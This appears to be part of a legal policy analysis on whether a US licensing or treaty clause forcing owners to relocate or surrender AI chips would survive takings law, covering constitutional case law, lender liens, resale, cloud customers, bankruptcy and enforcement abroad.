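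The justices left open how closely a condition imposed on a class must fit each member. Justice Gorsuch thought that the standard could not change with the number of people affected. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, stressed that the Court had never ruled against fees based on reasonable formulas. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, raised the preliminary question of whether the demand would be a taking if the government ordered it outside the permit process. If it would not, the test for permit conditions does not apply. The test would probably not apply to a ban on large training runs, since a ban restricts use, but it would apply to an order to deliver chips.

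Sheetz then lost in the California Court of Appeal in July 2025. Mondaq's *A Sigh of Relief for Public Agencies* reports that the court required a class-wide condition to be tailored as specifically as one aimed at a single project. Still, according to Best Best & Krieger's *Court of Appeal Upholds Traffic Impact Fee Post-Sheetz* (2025), an agency could satisfy the court with credible data and a reasonable method, without a finding for each parcel. According to the County of El Dorado's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the county had forecast growth over 20 years, divided its territory into eight zones and estimated how many trips each type of building generates.

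The ruling has almost no authority now. The California Supreme Court ordered it depublished, so lawyers cannot cite it as precedent in the state's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case again (Hodges 2026, *Sheetz after Sheetz*). Hodges, who writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights group, argues that the Court of Appeal should have asked about the effect of one house instead of reviewing the county's method. He also cites another El Dorado case, *Alliance for Responsible Planning v. Taylor*, which is still binding in California. In that case, the court refused to let the county charge new projects for traffic beyond their own.

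A university with 16 H100s could make a good argument from *Alliance* that the danger comes from companies with a hundred thousand chips, and that it should not have to give up property because of what they might do. Its cluster would need about two years to complete a training run large enough to be banned under the MIRI draft treaty. The government could reply that small clusters become dangerous when their owners pool them, but it would need evidence for the threshold it chose. If Congress wants a surrender clause to survive, a technical study of what clusters of different sizes can do, published before the clause takes effect, would be as useful as El Dorado's traffic forecasts.

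### Oyster shells and raisins

Two U.S. Supreme Court cases deal with businesses that had to hand over goods as a condition of trading. In one, *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), Maryland required oyster packers to give the state 10% of their empty shells each year, or the cash value if the state preferred. The state used the shells to maintain its oyster beds. The Court upheld the requirement as a license tax paid in goods and found no taking, though it called the shells ordinary articles of commerce.

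Raisin growers faced a much larger demand under a federal program meant to keep prices stable. In some years they had to set aside part of their crop for a committee appointed by the Secretary of Agriculture, which could sell the raisins abroad or give them away. The share was 47% in 2002–2003 and 30% the next year. Growers were entitled to any profit left after expenses, but in one of those years there was none. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to take part and turned away the trucks the government sent to collect their raisins. Officials fined them the value of the raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000, according to the U.S. Supreme Court.

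In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that nobody had to sell raisins, and that growers who disliked the terms could plant something else or sell their grapes for wine. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this argument. He wrote that selling produce across state lines is an ordinary use of one's own property. The government can regulate such sales, but permission to make them is not a special benefit that officials can "hold hostage, to be ransomed by the waiver of constitutional protection." Only Justice Sotomayor disagreed that the program took the growers' property. Roberts relied partly on a 1982 case about cable television boxes, in which the Court had said that a landlord does not give up compensation for a physical occupation by choosing to rent out apartments, because otherwise a city could demand free offices in every rental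 building.

He distinguished *Monsanto* because a license to sell dangerous chemicals is a valuable benefit, which the company received in exchange for information about those dangers. He distinguished *Leonard* because Maryland owned the oysters in its waters, so the packers were giving up shells in exchange for a share of the state's property. This second distinction is weak. At the U.S. Supreme Court argument in *Horne*, Justice Kagan asked why the shells did not belong to the fishermen once they had landed the oysters. Some of the packers' oysters also came from other states, so Maryland could hardly have owned them. *Leonard* may be better understood as a case about a modest tax that nobody challenged as a tax. It could support an annual license fee payable in computing time, but not a clause requiring a company to surrender every chip it has.

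For AI chips, the most worrying thing about *Horne* is that the Supreme Court reversed the lower court without discussing whether the raisin program's demand was connected or proportionate to its goal. The lower court had compared the program to a building permit, applied the test from *Dolan*, and found the demand proportionate to the goal of an orderly market. The connection was clear, since the program raised prices by keeping raisins off the market. A surrender clause for chips could therefore fit its purpose perfectly and still fail if a court sees the license as permission to carry on an ordinary business. However, Roberts limited his answer to "at least in this case," so a court could treat chips differently. Law professors Echeverria and Blumm (2016) expected the decision to matter far beyond raisins because it raises the question of how the Takings Clause applies to personal property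 in general.

### Inspectors and other access conditions

Making inspection a condition of a license is much safer. California had let union organizers onto farms for three hours a day, 120 days a year, and in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking. According to a blog at Lewis & Clark Law School, Justice Breyer's dissent warned that the ruling could endanger many kinds of government inspections, from food products to preschools.

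Roberts answered that the government may require access in return for a benefit "such as a permit, license, or registration" if the condition meets the test from *Nollan* and *Dolan*. Reasonable health and safety inspections should pass easily. The farm rule failed because admitting union organizers was unrelated to any benefit the growers received. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, reads the exception as also covering access that an owner must allow to avoid a risk to the public.

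This passage helps the case for chip monitoring. Roberts's examples include federal inspections of nuclear material, hydroelectric projects, pesticides and drugs, so the test no longer applies only to land. Safety inspections of a licensed data center would fit that list. Permanent monitoring equipment is a harder case because it stays on the owner's property, but its connection to the license would be just as close.

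Roberts was writing about access to property, though, and an inspection leaves the property with its owner. Nothing in the passage suggests that Congress could require a drug company to hand over its factory in return for a license. Relocation falls between inspection and surrender, because the government gains mostly the ability to monitor the chips. If owners can choose among private data centers, a court could reasonably treat relocation as a stronger form of inspection.

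### Is there a right to export?

Another line of cases supports the government on export licenses. Under an 1897 law, customs officials in New York rejected a shipment of tea that fell below the official quality standard. The importer did not send it out of the country within the six months allowed, so officials destroyed it. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), the Supreme Court denied the importer any payment. It reasoned that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations that would limit Congress's power to decide what may be imported and on what terms. The Court repeated this reasoning in 1933, when it held that the University of Illinois had to pay duty on imported scientific instruments.

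Both cases are about imports, but Congress's constitutional power over foreign commerce covers exports too. In *Knox v. Lee* (1871), the Supreme Court assumed that an embargo can cause merchants great losses without giving them a claim to compensation. Nvidia, or a customer in Malaysia, therefore seems unlikely to win compensation just because the Commerce Department refused a license.

Having no right to a license does not settle what the department may demand for granting one. Sindermann had no right to his next contract, but the Court still let him sue. The trade cases also differ from a surrender clause because the government kept nothing in them. Buttfield's tea was never lawfully in the American market, and he could have sold it elsewhere. A surrender clause would apply to chips that the buyer had paid for, installed and used with the government's approval, and it might give those chips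 to the United States.

Even so, export conditions are easier to defend than any others. Permission to ship a controlled item abroad looks much more like a special benefit than permission to sell raisins in another state. The condition is also closely connected to the reason for the license, since the department restricts these chips because of what foreign users might do with them, and an order to return them or move them to a monitored site addresses that same risk. The condition is proportionate as long as it covers only the chips exported under the license. If the department made a Malaysian operator hand over servers from other suppliers too, or made Nvidia give up chips in California, it would be using the license as leverage. The 15% revenue share that Nvidia and AMD agreed to in 2025 also uses the license as leverage, because a payment to the Treasury does not reduce the risk from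 a chip in China.

The biggest advantage is that many foreign buyers probably cannot bring a takings claim in an American court. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), a woman in Uzbekistan said that local authorities had demolished her cafeteria at the request of the US embassy next door. The Federal Circuit rejected her claim because she had no substantial connection to the United States. A Malaysian company that buys servers for a site near Kuala Lumpur might be in the same position, although it could argue that its contracts with American suppliers are a substantial connection.

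American companies keep their constitutional rights when they put chips abroad. If Microsoft shipped its own servers to a data center in Sweden under a license with a surrender clause, it could challenge the clause as an unconstitutional condition. So the argument from foreign trade is weakest against the companies that own most of the world's AI computing power.

### Licenses to run chips and registration of ownership

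Congress could instead make it illegal to operate a large AI data center without a license. The main dispute would be whether such a license is a benefit. In *Horne*, Roberts repeated *Nollan*'s statement that the right to build on one's own land "cannot remotely be described as a 'governmental benefit'," even though owners may need a permit. A company would argue the same about running computers in its own building.

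The government's best answer is to compare advanced AI to pesticides. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, interprets the passage on pesticides and raisins as suggesting that owners may have to give up more where there is a serious danger to health. How well the comparison works depends on what the license permits. A license for training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the MIRI draft treaty would ban them, could plausibly count as special permission to do something hazardous. The license a hospital needs to read medical scans with 16 chips looks much more like permission to sell raisins. For the surrender duty to survive in court, Congress should probably attach it to the dangerous activity and set the threshold well above 16 chips.

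Congress could not get around this by declaring that nobody has a right to run AI chips. Wisconsin could set the price of the dams in *Fox River* because its courts had already held that nobody could dam a river without permission. The *Cedar Point* majority repeated an older warning that a state may not turn private property into public property just by saying so.

Registration of possession is the weakest basis for a surrender duty, because the owner gets only permission to keep something that anyone may own today. A company that already has its chips would have to agree to give them up later just to keep them now. A buyer who registers new chips has a slightly weaker claim to compensation, because Congress could have restricted the sale, but the Hornes won even though they conceded that the government could have restricted raisin sales. Registration can support duties to report and to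 admit inspectors, which *Cedar Point* expressly allows. If the same form also required owners to surrender their chips, the government would most likely have to pay full market value for them.

### Applying the test to the sample clause

If Congress adopts the sample clause for licensed data centers and a court agrees that the license is a real benefit, paragraph 2, which requires owners to move their chips to a monitored facility, should pass. Someone could use an unmonitored cluster to carry out a banned training run in secret, and moving the chips addresses that risk. The owner keeps title and remote access, the government pays for the move, and the Secretary may approve the building where the chips already stand. That last option answers the objection that defeated Tigard, because the government would not demand a move where on-site monitoring would be enough. But the clause says only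 that the Secretary "may" approve the building. It would be safer if it required approval whenever the site meets published security standards.

Paragraph 3 requires delivery and transfers title to the government. Surrender prevents misuse, so it is connected to the government's purpose, but its proportionality is doubtful for the same reason as in the floodplain case. The city needed the land to stay empty but did not need public access to it. Similarly, the United States needs to keep the chips from being used to train dangerous models but may not need to own them. The government would have to show that monitoring, relocation or sale to an approved data center was not enough, for instance because the treaty itself orders chips destroyed. As drafted, the clause lets "the treaty or the declaration" require surrender without any finding that these alternatives are inadequate.

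The payment terms have to pass separately under *Nollan*, which requires a condition to serve the purpose of the permit. The Texas company would lose $350,000 under an unpaid version of the clause and $100,000 under the sample clause, but the government would get the same chips and the same reduction in risk either way. Any discount is therefore hard to defend, because withholding the money only saves the Treasury money and does nothing to make AI safer.

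Government lawyers could reply that landowners get no payment when they deed over a strip for a road that their project will clog. The comparison is imperfect because those owners give up part of their land to offset the effects of developing the rest, and they keep the development. The Texas company would lose what the license allowed it to have. A better comparison is a permit for a temporary building, which the owner must remove when the permit expires, though the owner keeps the materials. On that model, Congress could fairly require a licensee to shut a cluster down or sell it to an approved operator after a treaty takes effect, but could not so easily require the licensee to give the chips to the government without payment.

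If the clause required the government to pay full market value, the problem would mostly disappear, because the owner would not be giving up any right to compensation. Justice Thomas might still doubt that taking chips to lock them in a warehouse is a "public use," as he did in *Horne* about taking raisins to give away or sell to exporters. But the Supreme Court has long accepted a broad public purpose as enough.

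If the clause paid less, the $250,000 would count toward what the government owes, but the government could not make up the difference by pointing to other benefits of the treaty. In *Horne*, the government argued that the program had raised the price of the raisins that growers could still sell. Justice Breyer, joined by two others, would have sent the case back to work out how much, but the majority refused. Under the majority's approach, a company that surrendered half its chips could probably claim their full value even if the treaty had made the rest worth more by making computing scarce.

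If the government lost this argument, it would usually still get the chips but have to pay for them, because courts do not normally block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation later. The law behind the raisin program did not let the Hornes sue for compensation later, so they were allowed to raise the Constitution as a defense to the fine. After more than ten years of litigation, they paid nothing. A chip owner who did the same could keep an unmonitored cluster running throughout the litigation. Congress should state that owners may sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but must deliver the chips first.

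A company might also refuse to sign and challenge the clause as soon as it appears, years before any treaty, because under *Koontz* the unlawful demand is itself the injury. A court might call that premature, since the trigger may never occur. But an early ruling would be useful to both sides, because the government would learn whether the clause was valid before it had to budget for the surrender.

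### Consent in a private sale contract

Nvidia could put a surrender clause in its own sales contracts. The Constitution restrains governments, not companies, so the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions would not apply if Nvidia decided on its own to reserve a right to buy chips back at a fixed price. A customer who wanted to escape the clause would have to rely on contract law, which offers much less help to a business that had lawyers when it signed.

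The Supreme Court has even let companies waive constitutional protections in such deals. In *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972), a warehouse company that was behind on its payments had agreed that its creditor could get a court judgment against it without notice or a hearing. The Court enforced the agreement because the company had negotiated it and received easier terms in return. It warned that the result might differ if one side had far more bargaining power and the other got nothing for its promise. A customer could cite that warning against Nvidia, which designs the vast majority of AI chips. The best protection against that argument would be a visible discount for accepting the clause, ideally with an option to buy the same chips without it.

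The government could provide that discount itself by giving a tax credit to buyers who accept the clause. If everyone else remained free to buy chips without the clause, buyers who accepted it would really be consenting, which they are not when a license is compulsory. A credit of $100,000 would have covered the Texas company's entire shortfall, and many buyers would presumably accept less, since the trigger might never occur.

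None of this works if Congress orders Nvidia to include the clause, or if the Commerce Department makes it a condition of Nvidia's own licenses. The buyer then faces a government demand, even though it appears in a company's contract. In the cable box case, New York had only required landlords to let private companies install the equipment, and the Supreme Court still found a taking. A court would look at who had insisted on the clause, and if the government had, it would probably apply the same limits as for a license.

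## Does the duty bind lenders, later buyers and cloud customers?

The Texas company signed the surrender clause, but by the time a treaty takes effect, other parties will often have rights in its servers. A bank may hold them as security for a loan. The company may have leased them to an operator that rents computing to dozens of customers, or sold them to someone who never saw the license.

Lenders, later buyers and cloud customers, like the owner, could usually sue only for compensation, not to stop the surrender. A lender that never accepted the surrender clause probably has a claim for compensation, but a cloud customer probably does not. A later buyer is not bound by a contract it never signed, though Congress could bind it by statute.

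### How much lenders have at stake

Companies increasingly borrow money to buy AI chips and pledge the chips as collateral. In June 2025, xAI signed a $5 billion loan agreement on these terms. If it defaults, the lenders may take over Colossus, its 200,000-GPU cluster outside Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they recover the debt, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026).

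The deals of 2026 were much larger. In the summer, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led a $36 billion financing to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. In October, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, announced a $40 billion lease of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Miller, 2026, *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*). That financing closed in late November at $44 billion (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*). Nvidia (2026) also announced in August that it had signed memorandums with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, though final agreements were still pending. The deals will use computing hardware as collateral for new debt, according to Gillespie (2026).

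Under the SpaceX deal, Apollo buys the chips and SpaceX pays to use them for about five years. Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, describes this as a "hell-or-high-water" lease, meaning SpaceX must keep paying whatever happens to the chips. The lenders worry that SpaceX might launch the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them. Lenders, like regulators, want to know where the chips are and be able to reach them, so a regulator could ask for copies of the location reports that borrowers send to their lenders.

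The building can also have a separate owner. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, according to figures from the rating agency Moody's reported by the financial news service IFR. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana belongs to a special-purpose company that Meta owns jointly with the investment firm Blue Owl, and that company borrowed $27.3 billion. A regulator who wants to move a cluster may therefore have to deal with separate companies that own the chips, own the building and run the machines, plus the lenders to each.

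### The unfinished boats

The main authority on creditors is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Armstrong et al. v. United States* (1960). The Rice Shipbuilding Corporation agreed to build 11 personnel boats for the Navy. The contract had a term resembling a surrender clause, which let the government demand title to the unfinished boats and the materials on hand if Rice defaulted. Rice did default, and the government took ten hulls and moved them to naval shipyards in other states.

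Rice had not paid several suppliers. Maine law gave them liens on the boats and materials, meaning a right to have the property seized to satisfy the debt. But nobody can enforce a lien against federal property without the government's consent, so the transfer left the suppliers with nothing to collect from.

The government argued that the boats had always been meant for the Navy, so no lien could attach to them. Justice Black wrote for the majority that Rice owned the boats until the government demanded them, and that the mere prospect of federal ownership did not prevent liens from attaching. The government also argued that the suppliers' liens were subject to its option to take title. Black rejected this because the suppliers were not parties to the contract. State law had created their liens, and nothing in the record showed that Rice could narrow them by contracting with someone else.

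Finally, the government suggested that the liens were worthless because it had a prior lien for about $141,000 in advance payments. But Rice had spent some $198,000 by then, so the boats might have sold for more than the government's share. The Court sent the case back for a judge to work out what the suppliers had lost.

Justice Harlan and two colleagues dissented because they thought the government had only used its power to make contracts and its ordinary immunity from suit, and had never set out to take the liens. This fairly describes what officials intended, but the government gained what the suppliers lost, and no private buyer could have wiped out the liens that way.

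A drafter might try to avoid *Armstrong* by giving the government title to the chips from the start. In a 1910 case about a dredge, the government had taken title in stages as it paid for the work, and the Court held that suppliers could not enforce their liens. But Black pointed out in *Armstrong* that nobody in the dredge case had asked for compensation, so that case is doubtful support for this approach. Few companies would also be willing to pay full price for chips that the government owned.

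### What *Armstrong* means for chip loans

A bank that lends against AI chips has a weaker argument than Rice's suppliers in one respect. Its lien comes from the borrower, which generally cannot pledge more than it owns. If the surrender clause limits the Texas company's title, it also limits the bank's collateral. But if the clause is only the company's promise to accept a low price, the bank can argue that it isn't bound because it never made that promise.

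Suppose the company still owes the bank $300,000 when it surrenders chips worth $350,000 and the payment under the clause is $250,000. The chips had covered the whole debt, but now the bank is $50,000 short even if it receives the full payment, and it could rely on *Armstrong* to claim the difference from the government. Paragraph 4 of the sample clause makes this worse by directing the payment to the Holder. If the company spent the $250,000 and then failed, the bank could claim up to $300,000, and the government could end up paying $550,000 for chips worth $350,000. The clause should require payment to lenders first, with any remainder going to the owner.

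Such gaps would be common if lenders kept to the terms of the SpaceX deal. SpaceX will pay quarterly, and each payment includes 5% of the equipment's cost, so it will repay the cost in about five years. The price in the sample clause falls to zero in four years. After two years, SpaceX would still owe 60% of the cost, while the price would be 50% of it. On $44 billion of equipment, the gap would be $4.4 billion after two years and $8.8 billion after four.

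Under a hell-or-high-water lease, SpaceX would have to keep paying rent for chips it no longer had, unless the contract made an exception for government orders. SpaceX might have its own claim for compensation from the government, since a tenant has a property right in what it leases. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate a tenant for occupying part of the tenant's leased warehouse. A surrender clause therefore needs signatures from both the owner and the operator.

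The amount a lender could recover depends on the chips' value, which is disputed. Banks and investors seem to value Nvidia's chips lower than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). In *AI Credit*, the rating agency KBRA gives more weight to how durable the income from the hardware is than to the hardware alone. If the treaty lowered the chips' value, the lender's claim would shrink too, unless the law fixed an earlier valuation date.

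Paragraph 5 of the sample clause forbids the Holder to pledge chips to anyone who has not accepted the clause in writing. A bank that signed could hardly argue, as Rice's suppliers did, that it was not a party to the agreement, although it could still challenge the government's right to demand its signature. The paragraph does not cover liens that arise by operation of law. A repair firm with an unpaid bill, a state tax office or a creditor who wins a lawsuit can get a lien this way, as the suppliers in *Armstrong* did. Only a statute can rank the surrender duty ahead of these liens.

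The statute also has to come before the loan. In *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress had taken a bank's property by removing important rights the bank held under an existing mortgage. In *United States v. Security Industrial Bank* (1982), the Court read a new bankruptcy law canceling certain liens to cover only liens created after Congress passed the law, because canceling older ones might have been a taking. Congress has much more freedom to set terms for future loans.

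### Printer cartridges and later buyers

If the Texas company sells its servers to an Ohio firm without mentioning the clause, it has broken its promise, but the Ohio firm hasn't promised anything. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017) shows how little a seller can do about this. Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount of about 20% to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empty cartridges from those customers, refilled them and resold them. Lexmark had no contract with these resellers, so it sued them for patent infringement.

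Lexmark lost even though the parties agreed that Impression Products, the one reseller left in the case, had known about the restrictions. Chief Justice Roberts held that a company's patent rights in an item end when it sells the item, whatever conditions it attaches and wherever in the world the sale takes place. He traced the rule to English law, which had long disfavored limits on the resale of goods. He gave the example of a shop that repairs and sells used cars, which could hardly stay in business if the maker of every part could sue over restrictions the shop had never agreed to.

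Nvidia therefore could not use its patents to enforce a surrender clause against the Ohio firm. It could sue the Texas company for breach of contract, but that would not recover the chips. A technical lock might not work either, since resellers found ways around the microchip that Lexmark had put in its discounted cartridges to block refills.

Nvidia would have more control if it leased the chips and kept title to them. The Texas company could not then transfer ownership to anyone, and Nvidia could demand the chips back from whoever had them. But Nvidia would have to wait years for money it now receives at once, or find firms like Apollo that would own the chips and accept the clause.

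### What a registry could change

*Impression Products* limits what sellers can do with patents, but Congress can still restrict resale by statute. Chief Justice Roberts assumed that Congress accepts the old rule against restricting resale unless a law clearly departs from it. Some laws do. For example, the owner of a registered machine gun may not transfer it until ATF approves the new owner and registers the gun to that person. Export rules also apply to each successive holder of a chip. A statute could likewise put the surrender duty on whoever possesses a covered chip, without requiring each new holder to sign an agreement.

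Buyers and lenders would still need a way to find out about the duty. A lender usually protects its lien by filing a notice in a state office under the borrower's name. Someone buying used servers from the Ohio firm would search under that firm's name and could easily miss a filing against the Texas company. A federal registry indexed by each chip's serial number would solve this. It could show the public that a duty or a loan exists while keeping the chip's location confidential.

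The registry would also need legal force. Federal law already provides a model in its rules for ships and aircraft. Until a sale or mortgage of a federally documented ship is filed with the government, it generally does not bind outsiders who do not know about it. Congress could apply the same rule to chips and add that a recorded surrender duty outranks every later sale, loan or lien. Similarly, a federal tax lien does not prevail over a buyer or a secured lender until officials have filed notice of it.

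The registry will contain mistakes, if only because chips break and each replacement needs a new entry. McNulty puts the failure rate at roughly 9% a year, which would mean some 18,000 failures annually in a cluster the size of Colossus. If a buyer checks the registry and finds no duty recorded, ordinary property rules would favor letting the buyer keep the chip free of the duty. That would be unwise where the purpose is to stop secret training runs. Congress could instead require the buyer to surrender the chip in return for its full market value.

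### Customers who lose their computing

If a cloud company surrenders a cluster that an AI developer has reserved for two years, the developer also loses valuable computing time, though it never possessed the chips. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923) suggests that the government would owe the developer nothing.

Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at a price below the market. In October 1917, before the first delivery, the government requisitioned all the plate that Allegheny would make in 1918. It ordered Allegheny not to perform the contract and threatened to take over the whole plant if it tried. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

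Justice Sutherland accepted that Omnia's contract was property but held that the government had not taken it. The government had taken Allegheny's steel, for which it owed Allegheny just compensation rather than the contract price, but it had not acquired Omnia's right to demand delivery. The order had ended the contract, and Sutherland wrote, "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things." He also worried that a ruling for Omnia would leave the government owing money on an enormous number of contracts, because it had taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war.

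*Omnia* and *Armstrong* are hard to reconcile from the losers' point of view, since the government destroyed something valuable in both. The usual distinction is that Rice's suppliers had a right in particular boats, while Omnia had a right to Allegheny's performance. A cloud customer looks more like Omnia, because the provider can normally run the customer's work on any suitable machine. Sutherland also cited a case in which the British government requisitioned a chartered ship and the charterer's rights ended. That case weakens the claim of even a customer who reserves a particular cluster, if the provider keeps possession of it and operates it. A company that leases the servers outright, as SpaceX does, has a stronger claim.

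The government could lose this protection if it took over the customer's contract. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials had requisitioned a shipbuilding contract itself, along with the benefit of what the buyer had already paid, so the buyer was entitled to compensation. A developer could make the same argument if the Defense Department took over its reserved computing and used up its prepaid credit, but not if the department just locked the chips in a warehouse.

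Customers would have a separate interest in the data they had stored on the machines. A surrendered server might contain a developer's model weights, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Monsanto*. The clause should give customers time within the 60 days to copy and erase their data. Cloud contracts should specify who gets a refund if a surrender order cuts off service.

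### If the owner is bankrupt

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most attempts to collect debts or seize the debtor's property, but the Bankruptcy Code exempts governments enforcing their police and regulatory powers. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it extended this exemption to any organization exercising authority under that treaty. It could do the same for the technical body of an AI treaty.

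A bankrupt owner's estate would probably have to obey a statutory order to relocate chips. An order to hand over title at half price is less certain to bind the estate, because courts may see the government as protecting its own finances rather than the public. A duty that exists only in Nvidia's sales contract is weaker still, because the estate could reject the contract and leave Nvidia with a claim for damages alongside the other unpaid creditors. Bankruptcy judges can also approve sales free of other parties' interests in the property, so the regulator should ask for any sale order to state that the surrender duty continues.

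### The order of steps

The regulator should record the duty before a chip leaves the manufacturer, since any lien that attaches first may support a claim like the one in *Armstrong*. There is little time to pass a law that allows this. SpaceX's leases begin in the first half of 2027 and run for about five years, so if a law passed in 2028, lenders would already have advanced the money.

For new loans, the lender would accept the recorded duty before taking the chips as collateral. For existing loans, officials would have to search the state filings, notify each lender and offer it something for its consent, such as the right to be paid before the owner. If a lender refused, the registry should record that its lien predates the duty, so that the government can budget for the claim.

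Congress should make unrecorded resales void only once buyers can check the registry. Before then, the rule would void purchases by honest buyers who had no way to learn of the duty. Once the rule is in force, the registry should refuse to record a sale until the buyer has accepted the clause and any lender has received notice.

When the trigger occurs, the regulator would notify everyone listed for each chip, not just the owner. When owners and lenders disagree about how to divide the payment, the government can deposit the money with a court, as it often does when it condemns land, and collect the chips before the dispute is settled.

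## Would foreign courts and governments enforce the clause?

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 Nvidia chips for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. BIS licenses the export on the condition that the company ship the chips to a monitored facility abroad within 60 days of an AI treaty taking effect. The company signs an acknowledgment. In 2029 the treaty takes effect with the United States but not Malaysia as a member, and the company refuses to ship the chips.

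A Malaysian court would probably not order a company to surrender or relocate its chips just because a US license required it. But if the Malaysian government wanted the chips moved, it could get them out of the building within days. Enforcing the clause therefore depends on the host government's cooperation, which the US should secure before the chips arrive.

### What US law can reach

International lawyers distinguish between a state's powers to make law, to judge disputes and to compel obedience. Voetelink (2022), in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*, explains that a state may sometimes make law for events abroad but may not enforce it on another state's territory without that state's consent.

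Congress can write a statute that covers the chips near Kuala Lumpur. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, as it has in export law. An American judge would therefore consider the Malaysian company to have broken the law.

It is less clear whether international law allows the United States to make such a rule. A state needs a genuine connection to whatever it regulates. The obvious connection here is that the chips are American, but a state's authority over its nationals covers people and companies, and Voetelink points out that an object has no nationality. Another possible basis is the protective principle, which lets a state act against foreign conduct that threatens its security. This basis is stronger for AI chips than for most goods because the United States controls them on security grounds. Still, the principle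 traditionally covers acts that most legal systems treat as crimes, such as counterfeiting another country's currency, and running a data center in Malaysia is not such an act.

An American court can give orders to anyone within its jurisdiction. If the company has a bank account in New York, or agreed in its purchase contract that US courts could hear disputes, a judge could order it to return the chips and fine it for every day it refused. If it has nothing in the United States, it can ignore the order.

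Malaysian courts would not enforce the judge's order to deliver chips either. Like English courts, they generally enforce a foreign judgment only if it is for a fixed sum of money. Courts can refuse to enforce even a money judgment. In *United States v. Inkley* (1988), the English Court of Appeal refused to let the US government collect a civil judgment on a bond that guaranteed a defendant's appearance at his criminal trial, because the real purpose of the claim was to enforce American criminal law.

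US marshals cannot enter the data center without Malaysia's permission. Shipping the chips out could also require permission, because exporters of high-performance AI chips of US origin have needed a Malaysian permit since July 2025 and must notify the authorities 30 days ahead. The notice period would take up half of the 60 days. Malaysia introduced the rule to help stop smuggling, but it could also refuse a permit to keep the chips in the country.

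### A Maori carving in London

The United States would have more success if it could claim to own the chips. But under an almost universal rule, the law of the place where goods are located determines who owns them. A US statute cannot by itself transfer title to a server in Malaysia.

New Zealand ran into a related problem when it tried to recover a Maori carving, five wooden panels from the front of a food store. A man found the panels in a swamp in 1972 and sold them to a London dealer, who took them out of the country without a permit and sold them to George Ortiz, a collector in Geneva, for $65,000. When kidnappers took Ortiz's daughter in 1977, he sent his collection to Sotheby's in London to raise the ransom. New Zealand sued three days before the auction, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Attorney General of New Zealand v Ortiz* (1982).

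In *Attorney General of New Zealand v Ortiz* (1983), New Zealand claimed ownership of a carving under a statute under which an illegally exported historic article "shall be forfeited to Her Majesty." The House of Lords held that forfeiture took effect only when New Zealand officials seized the article. They had never seized the carving, so New Zealand did not own it.

Paragraph 3 of the sample clause has the same weakness, since title passes to the United States "on delivery." Until the Malaysian company hands over the chips, the United States owns nothing it could sue for. Redrafting the clause so that title passes when the treaty takes effect would not help much, because the chips would already be in Malaysia. New Zealand's statute could at least have transferred title to the carving while it was still in New Zealand.

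All three judges in the English Court of Appeal would have rejected New Zealand's claim even if it had acquired title under its own law. Lord Denning thought the forfeiture was an exercise of sovereign power, which does not extend beyond a state's borders. The other two saw the statute as penal, and courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws. The House of Lords expressly left the question open.

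In *Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran v The Barakat Galleries Limited* (2007), the Court of Appeal gave a fuller answer. Iran wanted a London gallery to return eighteen ancient carved jars, bowls and cups, which it said looters had dug up. The court assumed that this was true and held that Iran could sue, because Iranian law had made newly found antiquities the property of the state without taking them from any earlier owner. But the court added that a state that takes property from a private owner by compulsion must have had possession of it before it can claim it in England.

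A surrender clause falls on the unenforceable side of that line, since the Malaysian company bought the chips and owns them. The United States lost a similar claim in 1971, in *Brokaw v. Seatrain*. Its tax officials had served notice that they were seizing goods aboard an American ship bound for England, and under US law the notice took effect at once. The English court refused to hand over the goods. Lord Denning said the result might have been different if officials had first put the goods in a warehouse in Baltimore. Foreign courts would therefore probably respect American title once the United States had the chips, but would not help it get them.

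### Claims that a private company could bring

English law leaves more room for a state to sue when a private person could bring the same kind of claim. Between 2012 and 2015, Denmark's tax authority paid out about £1.44 billion in refunds that it says fraudsters obtained by claiming for shares they did not own. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2023), the UK Supreme Court let the authority sue in London because any fraud victim could have brought the same claim. A Malaysian appeal court had allowed a parallel Danish lawsuit in 2021. The UK judges quoted with approval the lawyer F. A. Mann's view that a state may sue abroad to recover its own property or money due under a contract.

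This suggests two ways to draft around *Ortiz*. The United States or the manufacturer could keep title and lease the chips to the Malaysian company. A claim to recover leased property is ordinary, and the owner would not need the clause to transfer title. Alternatively, the purchase contract could give Nvidia an option to buy the chips back if a treaty takes effect, and Nvidia could sue to enforce it.

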